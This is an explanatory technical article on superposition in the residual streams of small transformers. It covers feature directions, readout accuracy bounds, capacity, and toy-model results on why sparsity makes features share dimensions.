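# Superposition in the residual streams of small transformers, and encodings that use magnitude

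## The residual stream and the superposition hypothesis

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Each layer adds to these vectors, and the model uses the final ones to predict what comes next. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. According to the superposition hypothesis, this vector holds more features of the text than it has dimensions, because the features lie along directions that overlap. The hypothesis comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand. If it is true, it explains much of the difficulty of isolating those parts.

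### From tokens to predictions

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the residual stream at each position starts as the vector for the token at that position. Some designs add a second vector that encodes the position. Each layer then reads from the stream through a matrix multiplication and adds the result of its computation back to the stream.

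Attention heads move information between positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the choice of which positions a head reads is separate from the choice of what it copies. For the first choice, the head turns the vector at the current position into a query and the vectors at that position and all earlier ones into keys. The dot products of query and keys, after a function that makes them positive and sum to one, become the attention weights Aᵢⱼ: how much position i attends to position j. For the second choice the head has two further matrices, V and O, and its output is

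output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The separation has a cost that shows up in small models. A head attending back to "keep" copies the same vector whether the current word is "in" or "at". So if it raises the chance of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, its neurons, usually four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Finally, the layer multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size, and adds it to the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's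 parameters, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, attribute most feature extraction to them.

Most transformers also put a normalisation layer before each read. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that every step except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring matrices. The division multiplies the whole vector by a single number that differs from input to input, so it removes the vector's overall length but keeps the proportions between its parts. This distinction matters for any encoding that relies on magnitude.

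At the end an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the logits become probabilities for the next token. Since every layer only adds, the final stream is a plain sum:

final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Without normalisation, each logit is a sum of the same kind. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation and traced how it predicts the final "E" of ACETYLCHOLINE. The direct path from the current token gave its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". No path ranked "E" first, but "E" had the highest total because all three scored it fairly high.

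The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. If the stream were rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis and tend to use the word "neuron" only where one exists.

### What counts as a small model

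The networks that researchers have come closest to fully understanding are much smaller than large models such as GPT-3 (2020), which has 96 layers. *AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center in January 2026, contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) are similarly small, and one represents five features in two dimensions. The largest networks in this group are one- and two-layer transformers trained on real text. The model of Turner, Wu and Batson has 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

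Small transformers are attractive to study because one can write them out in full. In a one-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLP, the matrices multiply out into separate paths from input tokens to output logits, and each path is a table of numbers. Some of what researchers find in small models also appears in large ones. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, in two-layer models, and then found many of them in large models. ARC argues that anyone who hopes to fully understand a model with billions of parameters should probably first be able to do so easily for one with a few hundred.

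That point is still some way off. The largest *AlgZoo* model that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and substantial effort to understand one with 432 did not succeed. A complete description may also be too large to read. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of what a single attention head copies has about 2.5 billion entries. The 2021 paper compares understanding one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no longer a mystery but there is far too much detail to hold in one's head. The 2022 paper calls it very unclear whether findings from toy networks carry over to real ones.

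### Features as directions

The sum over layers records which component wrote what. It is exact, and it follows from the architecture. The superposition hypothesis depends on a second way of splitting the same vector, by what its pieces mean, and this one is an empirical claim. Write h for the residual stream at one position, with m dimensions, and suppose the model represents d features there. Then

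h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", with a value that measures how strongly it is present. The vector wᵢ is its feature direction, and the number fᵢ that multiplies wᵢ on a given input is its coefficient. Detecting a mention of a dog in raw text may take a very complicated computation, but only the last step, from the coefficients to h, has to be linear.

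The term "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three in 2022. The first, any function of the input, seemed too permissive because it would include "cat plus car". The second, any property that people can understand, seemed too narrow because a protein-folding model might discover something chemists have no name for. They tentatively preferred the third, which defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

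The choice of features affects whether a representation looks linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on it, which are linear classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Probes for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99 per cent of the time, so the transformer did encode the board linearly in those terms. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which on its own might suggest a nonlinear code.

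### The linear representation hypothesis, weak and strong

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) defines it relative to a list of properties. The hypothesis holds for a representation h if there are directions w₁, …, w_d such that h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ on the data in question, where fᵢ is the value of property i.

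The 2022 paper gave reasons to expect this. Neural networks consist mostly of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas a nonlinear code would take several. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that this argument combines. The first is that features enter the vector linearly, and the second is that a linear readout can recover them. Superposition gives reason to doubt the second claim even where the first is true. Normalisation may also favour directions, since rescaling a vector changes its length but not its direction.

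Researchers disagree about how many features the claim covers. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak form, that networks represent some features as linear directions, from a strong form, that they represent all features this way. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form much more speculative. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title, but was mainly rejecting the strong form combined with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning a person could read off. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim almost certainly false for transformer language models, but it also adds conditions to the claim, including that the directions be universal and disentangled.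 Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) present a cleaner challenge in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Their smallest networks keep a sequence in memory by writing each token at a different order of magnitude.

The weak form has the opposite problem, since hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues observe that finding a direction for one feature in one model provides little evidence about another feature or a later model. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature definition and dataset for every such claim. This seems right, and it makes the strong form more useful for testing, because a single well-documented exception counts against it.

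Chris Olah, a co-author of both the 2021 and the 2022 papers, returned to the 2022 definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that it had mixed up two ideas, that each feature occupies one dimension and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considered the second idea much deeper and tied it to two criteria. Composition as addition means that a model represents several features at once by adding their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that stretching a feature's vector expresses more of the same feature.

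Neither criterion requires a feature to be one-dimensional. The days of the week could lie on a circle and still meet both, provided that the angle encodes which day it is and the distance from the centre encodes how strongly the day is present. Because a change of meaning has to be a change of angle, an encoding that uses a vector's size to show which of two items came first seems to break the scaling criterion. Olah considered a third requirement, that a linear function be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but left it open and added that perhaps none of these definitions would last. But if representations turned out not to be linear in this sense, Olah thought the field would be "back to the drawing board".

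### Superposition and its two conditions

Interpretability researchers speculated about superposition before anyone had clearly demonstrated it in a neural network. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues noted that far more neurons communicate through the residual stream than it has dimensions. If each MLP layer has four neurons per stream dimension, the stream halfway through a 50-layer transformer has about 100 neurons per dimension before it and another 100 after it, all "somehow communicating in superposition". Elhage and colleagues had also made little progress in understanding the MLP neurons, and they suspected that superposition was the cause. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

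A year later, Elhage and colleagues tested the suspicion with toy models, small ReLU networks trained on artificial data whose features were known. They found that when the features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. This is geometrically possible because a space of m dimensions, which has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Similar ideas appeared earlier in neuroscience and in compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

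In 2022, superposition meant having more features than dimensions. Prieto and colleagues have since defined it more precisely, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses their definition. Under this definition, a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions.

The first is overlap: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other. The second is recoverability: a single readout, meaning any procedure that takes h and returns estimates f̂ᵢ of the feature values, gets every feature in the set right to a chosen tolerance ε. The measure of accuracy is

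R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var[fᵢ]

where E is the average over the data. It equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a readout that always guesses the feature's average value, and the condition is R²ᵢ ≥ 1 − ε. The readout need not be linear.

The definition needs both conditions. If a model writes two independent features along exactly the same direction, they overlap completely, but h depends only on the sum of their coefficients, so no readout can separate them. The second condition excludes this case, called a collision. The definition also differs from the 2022 criterion, which simply counts whether there are more features than dimensions. Two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart in a plane meet the new definition, even though the plane has room for them to be perpendicular. Conversely, having more features than dimensions guarantees that some pair overlaps, but not that a readout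 can recover their values.

The first condition concerns directions and not neurons, and Shi and colleagues show why with a small example. Take two neurons and two features, with the first feature along the first neuron's axis and the second along the second's. Each neuron responds to one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (−1, 1)/√2. The activations become

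first neuron = (f₁ − f₂)/√2, second neuron = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

and both neurons respond to both features. By the usual test they are polysemantic. Yet the inner product of w₁ and w₂ is still zero, and projecting h onto w₁ returns f₁ exactly. With f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1 the neurons read about 1.41 and 2.83, and the two projections give back 3 and 1. Nothing overlaps and nothing is lost.

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but so would two features with orthogonal directions rotated away from the neuron axes, so polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. This caution applies most strongly to the residual stream, where such a rotation does not affect the model's performance and single coordinates need not mean anything. If a third feature lies in the same plane, at least two of the three directions must overlap, whatever the rotation. Projecting onto one of the overlapping directions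 then picks up a contribution from the other whenever that other feature is active. This error is called interference.

### Finding the directions

The definition assumes that the feature directions are known. In a toy network they are, because each one is a column of a weight matrix. In a trained transformer, researchers first have to estimate them, which they do with a few tools.

A linear probe tests for a property that the researcher chooses in advance, as in the Othello case. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Its units, called latents, do not necessarily match the model's features. Shi and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature into several latents.

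Causal interventions change a network's activations and measure the effect on its output. In an interchange intervention, for example, Csordás and colleagues replace part of the network's internal state with the value it would have had on a different input, and check whether the output changes accordingly. A successful intervention shows that the output depends on the information that was replaced. This is stronger evidence than an accurate probe, which can recover information the network never uses.

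## How overlapping features are read back

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are independent, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, and the model writes them in opposite directions:

h = f₁ − f₂

The number h is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are. Shi and colleagues work out how well different readouts do on this code.

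A ReLU readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is right unless both features are present, in which case it returns 0 for each. That happens with probability p², so the mean squared error on each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.05, R² is about 0.947, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The total error over both features is 2p², or 0.005. If the model instead stored only f₁ and always read f₂ as 0, the total error would be p, or 0.05, ten times as much. Reading f₂ as its average value would lower this only to 0.0475.

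The best linear readout does much worse. The two features contribute equally to the variance of h, so h can account for only half the variance of either one, and R² stays at 1/2 however rare the features are. At p = 0.05 the best linear estimate of f₁ is 0.05 + h/2, which is 0.55 when only f₁ is present, 0.05 when h is 0, and −0.45 when only f₂ is present. These values estimate f₁ poorly, but a threshold at 0.3 still detects it correctly unless both features are present. A researcher looking only at the R² of a linear fit could conclude that the model had lost half of the feature's variance, even though one nonlinear step recovers nearly all of it.

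### Three directions in a plane

Three features can have unit directions that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that every pair has an inner product of −1/2. The readout projects h onto each direction and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with a positive value t, the projections are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative projections to zero, so the readout recovers all three feature values exactly.

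With two features active at value 1, the projections are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the readout picks out the right two features but halves their values. With values of 3 and 1, the projections are 2.5, −0.5 and −2, and the readout misses the weaker feature. The information is still in h, though. If values are never negative and at most two features are active, h lies in the sector between the two active directions, and a readout that first identified the sector could solve for both values exactly.

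When all three features are active at the same value, they cannot be recovered, because their directions sum to zero and h is 0, as it is when no feature is active. If features could take negative values, recovery could fail with fewer active features, because the third feature at −1 produces the same h as the first two at 1. Whether features are recoverable therefore depends on both the angles between their directions and which combinations of values occur.

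### Signal, cross-talk and residual

In general, a linear readout for feature i takes the inner product of h with a readout direction vᵢ. Let ξ stand for whatever part of the residual stream the listed features do not account for. Then

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ·ξ

The first term is the signal, the second is cross-talk from other active features, and the third is the residual. The projections in the plane used a tied readout, in which vᵢ is the feature direction wᵢ itself. Other readout directions can reduce cross-talk. For example, suppose two features have unit directions 60 degrees apart, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1/2, √3/2). When the residual is zero, a tied readout of the first feature returns f₁ + f₂/2. The readout direction v₁ = (1, −1/√3) is perpendicular to w₂, so it returns f₁ exactly. However, v₁ is about 15 per cent longer than w₁, so it can amplify a nonzero residual.

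Each readout direction must therefore be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the feature directions can overlap heavily. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives an extreme construction in which all the feature directions nearly coincide and a linear readout still recovers every value with a small error. The construction adds one large vector to every feature direction and a second large vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout direction, so the added vectors contribute almost nothing to the inner products. This works only with long vectors. If all the lengths are close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each readout direction must roughly match its own feature direction, and different features' directions must be nearly perpendicular.

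### How much overlap is unavoidable

When d unit directions share m dimensions and d is larger than m, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound gives the least possible value of the largest overlap:

maxᵢ≠ⱼ |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

To see why, put all the inner products into a d × d matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least d²/m, with equality when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of d leaves at least d(d − m)/m as the sum of the d(d − 1) squared overlaps, and at least one of them must reach the average.

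For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/2, which the 120-degree arrangement attains. For 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions, it is about 0.06, and adding more directions never raises it above 1/√256, or 0.0625. The bound on any single overlap is therefore low, and the difficulty comes from many small overlaps adding up.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that the bound holds for any linear readout, including untied ones, as long as every signal term has a gain of 1, meaning vᵢ·wᵢ = 1. Without that condition, shrinking all the readout directions could make the cross-talk look tiny, but it would shrink the signal too.

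The same argument gives a floor for the average squared cross-talk, (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). Borobia and colleagues give two reasons why closeness to this floor does not show that a code is well designed. Several copies of one perpendicular set of directions meet the floor exactly, although no readout could tell apart two features that share a direction. Random directions also come within 0.05 per cent of it. In the 40 published sets of learned directions they measured, mostly from sparse autoencoders, the least cross-talk that any linear readout could achieve was between 0.6 and 20 per cent above the floor. For autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy of one model, the excess was at most 0.7 per cent. This suggests that the excess comes from what the model learned and not from the fitting procedure, though the comparison covers only one model.

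### Fractions of a dimension

The Welch bound covers a whole set of directions. For single features, Elhage and colleagues used a measure they called dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied the same quantity under the name of capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and its capacity falls as other directions overlap with its own. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities add up to at most m, so one can think of Cᵢ as the fraction of a dimension that feature i receives.

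Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The capacity is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 in a 120-degree triangle and 2/5 in a regular pentagon. These capacities add up to one dimension for the pair and two each for the triangle and the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found all three shapes in trained toy networks, for reasons that depend on the training data and the loss.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is the squared correlation between fᵢ and its tied linear readout. The pair's capacity of 1/2 is therefore the same as the limit on the linear readout of h = f₁ − f₂. More generally, Shi and colleagues show that any linear readout of d uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, leaves a total squared error of at least d − m. The average R² is therefore at most m/d, however sparse the features are. A nonlinear readout can exceed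 this bound, as the ReLU's 0.947 on the pair shows.

### How the required width depends on the readout

If a stream of 4,096 dimensions held a million uncorrelated features of equal variance, a linear readout could reach an average R² of at most 0.004. However, R² is a harsh measure for rare features because it compares the squared error with the feature's variance, which is small. A feature that equals 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.0001. A typical error of 0.07 has a square of about 0.005, fifty times that variance, but the error is small compared with 1, so a threshold would remove it.

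Results about width therefore usually instead require every estimate to lie within ε of the true value. They also limit how many features are active at once. An input is k-sparse if at most k of its features are nonzero.

Suppose one fixed linear map has to meet this standard for every k-sparse input with values between −1 and 1. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a width of order k² log d / ε² is enough, and that a width of at least order (k²/log k) · log(d/k) is necessary. Shi and colleagues state the lower bound for a fixed ε below 1/2, a large d, and k between 2 and the order of log d. The required width grows roughly with the square of k, the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with d, the total number of features. For a fixed k, the stream can therefore hold a number of features exponential in its width.

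The upper bound comes from choosing directions at random. The contributions of k active features add up to less than ε if every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√m, so m must grow like k²/ε². For the lower bound, in any narrower stream some feature has at least 2k others that each interfere with its readout by more than ε/k. At least k of these shift the estimate in the same direction, so an input with exactly k of those active gives an error above ε.

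A readout that uses sparsity directly needs far less width. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) showed that a linear program can reconstruct a sparse signal from a small number of random measurements. For features in a residual stream, the program picks the set of coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed h. If the directions are suitable, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to recover every k-sparse input exactly.

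"Suitable" here means the restricted isometry property. The matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, must roughly preserve the length of every vector f with at most 2k nonzero entries:

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Wf‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

for some small δ. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain the factor of two. Two k-sparse inputs can differ in at most 2k places, and if W sends no such difference to zero, no two inputs collide. Random directions very probably have the property when the width is of order k log(d/k). The triangle lacks it for k = 2, because w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0.

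To illustrate the gap, Barin-Pacela and colleagues take a million features with 100 active at once. Sparse optimisation then needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000, with a typical transformer width of 4,096 in between. These figures indicate only rough scale because they set the unknown constant factors to 1. The lower bound for values between −1 and 1 also applies only when ε exceeds √5 · k^(3/2)/√d, which is about 2.2 here, larger than any error from always guessing 0.

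The quadratic cost also comes from demanding success on every k-sparse input, including the unluckiest combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. The directions are random, the set of active features is chosen independently of them, and the readout only has to succeed with high probability. In the noise-free case a tied linear readout then needs

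m ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2d/q)

where q is the permitted chance of failure. The width now grows with k instead of k². With a million features, ε = 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, 4,096 dimensions are enough for about 26 active features. The random construction that covers every combination of 26 would need roughly 174,000.

For a trained model, the typical case seems a better guide than the worst case to how accurately features can be read back, since training reduces average error and the combinations of features that interfere most may never occur. But trained directions are not random, and features that tend to appear together may overlap more or less than random directions would.

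### What a transformer layer can apply

An attention head's query, key and value readings are linear. An MLP neuron adds a bias to a linear reading and then applies a nonlinear function. The ReLU readouts of the pair and the triangle have this form, so one layer can apply them.

The neuron's nonlinearity can remove small cross-talk from a reading, but it does not change how the required width grows. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves this for features that are either present or absent, with k below √d and any increasing activation function. If such a neuron's output is positive exactly when a feature is present, a threshold on the inner product alone also separates the two cases. A ReLU therefore cannot help when cross-talk gives some inputs without the feature a larger inner product than some inputs with it.

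O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a related limit. When more than m features share m dimensions and two or more can be active at once, no single linear map followed by a pointwise nonlinearity can match the best sparse recovery on every allowed input, even where that recovery is exact. Adding outputs to the map doesn't remove the limit, because the values entering the nonlinearity still vary in only m dimensions. The theorem concerns the encoders of sparse autoencoders, but the reading half of an MLP layer has the same form.

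Sparse optimisation gets past this limit by repeatedly correcting its estimates. In one version, iterative hard thresholding, the algorithm estimates every feature linearly, keeps the k largest estimates, and rebuilds h from them. It then uses the difference between the rebuilt and the actual h to correct the estimates, and repeats the process. A single layer cannot run this loop, but a stack of layers might be able to. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders of this general kind, and infers that language models could pack features too densely for a standard sparse autoencoder to read.

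Transformers can run iterative recovery, but this is not evidence that trained models do. The weights would have to contain accurate feature directions, which are hard to learn. In tests on artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that iterative recovery was nearly perfect with the true directions at every scale they tried, but failed with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. Each layer also has a limited number of neurons to hold intermediate estimates, which restricts computing with features more than storing them. The realistic readout for a single layer is linear with a threshold.

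### Why counting needs finite precision

If the entries of the residual stream had unlimited precision, the number of dimensions would not limit what it could store. A single number can hold two others by alternating their digits, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.3572, and the same method works for any quantity of numbers. Some readout would recover them all exactly, so saying that a stream holds more features than it has dimensions would be meaningless.

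Counting becomes meaningful once there is a limit on precision. Suppose every coordinate lies between −R and R, and a readout can tell two values apart only if they differ by at least δ. Shi and colleagues note that the stream can then carry N distinct messages only if

log₂ N ≤ m log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, each dimension carries at most about 7.65 bits. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, so any readout at this precision needs at least about 190 dimensions. The number of bits grows roughly as k log(d/k), the same rate as the width needed for sparse optimisation, so no readout could improve on that rate at a fixed precision.

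Codes that look equally compact can also differ in how much precision they need. In the alternating-digit code, adding noise of 0.01 to 0.3572 changes the second number from 0.52 to 0.62, an error ten times the size of the noise. When features lie along directions, a disturbance ξ changes a linear estimate by at most the length of vᵢ times the length of ξ. The recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied, which write each token at a different order of magnitude, depend on precision much as the alternating digits do.

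## Why training makes features share dimensions

A network can store features along overlapping directions, but training produces this overlap only if it lowers the loss. Much of what researchers know about when this happens comes from a toy autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it.

### The toy autoencoder

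The input is a list f of d artificial feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the rest. The matrix W of feature directions compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than d. A tied readout, followed by a bias and a ReLU, estimates the values:

h = Wf, f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Using one matrix for both steps makes clear which direction belongs to which feature. The loss is the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ represents how much feature i would help a real network's predictions. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importances, and also trained a linear version without the ReLU for comparison.

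In one experiment, a linear network and a ReLU network each had 5 dimensions to represent 20 features, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network represented the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when features were active on every input. As features became sparser, the ReLU network stored more than five of them, at first by placing pairs of less important features in opposite directions. The most important features kept their own dimensions until sparsity was high.

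After training, each feature has a dimension to itself, shares dimensions with other features, or is dropped, which means the network gives it a vector of length zero. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, the network gave two of them a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four features in opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it kept all five in a pentagon.

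### Why sparsity favours sharing

For the linear network, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the second sum always outweighs the gain from storing an extra feature.

The ReLU changes the second sum. On inputs where a single feature is active with value 1, the loss is

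Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

A negative overlap now causes no error, and a slightly negative bias also removes the error from small positive overlaps, though it shrinks the signal too. The remaining error comes from inputs with several active features, and these inputs become rare as sparsity rises.

The case of two features in one dimension shows how importance enters. Let each feature be active with probability p, and let their importances be 1 and V, with V at most 1. If the network drops the less important feature and always guesses its mean, the loss is V(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores the two in opposite directions with zero biases, it errs only when both are active, and each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values. That loss is (1 + V)p²/6, so sharing wins when

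p < 4V/(2 + 5V)

Dropping a feature adds a loss roughly proportional to p, the probability that a feature is active, whereas making two features share a dimension adds a loss proportional to p². Sharing therefore gives a lower loss when p is small enough. If the two features are equally important, p has to be below 4/7. If the second is one tenth as important as the first, p has to be below 0.16. When features are active 5 per cent of the time, sharing gives a lower loss even if the second is only 3 per cent as important as the first.

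Elhage and colleagues mapped this case by training ten networks at each setting, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The resulting phase diagram has a region for each of the three states. The boundaries between regions are sharp because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes abruptly where two curves cross.

Shi and colleagues point out that the diagrams show the solutions training reached, and that the calculated boundaries come from comparing only a few candidate solutions. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom McGrath worked out the exact expected loss for a version without biases and found another regime. When both features are dense and important, both directions settle near 1/√2. This is a collision rather than superposition, because the directions coincide and each reading is the average of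 the two values. For two equally important features that are always active, the loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one feature or storing the two in opposite directions.

### The shapes that training found

To study geometry, Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important and equally sparse features 30 dimensions. One might expect each feature's capacity, its fraction of a dimension, to fall smoothly as sparsity rises. Instead the capacities clustered at a few values, each matching a regular shape:

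| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Several of the shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling charges settle on a sphere. The loss on single-feature inputs acts like this repulsion because it penalises feature directions that point the same way. Shapes also combined in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle and an opposite pair at right angles to it. Features in perpendicular subspaces do not interfere with each other, which limits how much error can build up on one input.

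Elhage and colleagues wrote that this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was partly peculiar to their model. Their tests with unequal features support this doubt. When they made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the other four moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse of the two shapes. Features of real text differ far more in frequency than this, so exact polygons seem unlikely there, even if the same trade-off applies.

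### An exact threshold in a quadratic model

Scherlis and colleagues derived the best allocation exactly, for a different task. Their network does not rebuild its features. It computes a weighted sum of their squares, y = Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ², using m squaring neurons, fewer than the number of features:

ŷ = ‖Wf‖² + b

The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. With the best bias, the expected loss is

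(k − 1) Σᵢ(‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where k is the kurtosis, the average of fᵢ⁴. Kurtosis is high when much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is active with probability p, and then uniform over a range centred on 0, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p). The sparser the features, the more weight the loss puts on representing each one at the right length, relative to the cost of overlap.

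Rewriting the loss in terms of capacities shows what a little more capacity Cᵢ is worth. Once each direction has its best length, the loss falls at the rate

2[(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

If k is above 3, this rate shrinks as Cᵢ grows, so it can be better to spread capacity over several features. If k is below 3, the rate grows with Cᵢ, so it is best to give the m most important features a full dimension each and drop the others.

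Above the threshold, the solution depends on a cut-off λ, set so that the capacities add up to m. Features with importance of at least λ get their own dimension, those below 2λ/(k − 1) get no capacity, and those in between share dimensions. With p = 0.05 the kurtosis k is 36, and features share if their importance is between about 6 and 100 per cent of λ. With p = 0.5 the range starts at 77 per cent, and with p = 0.6 it is empty.

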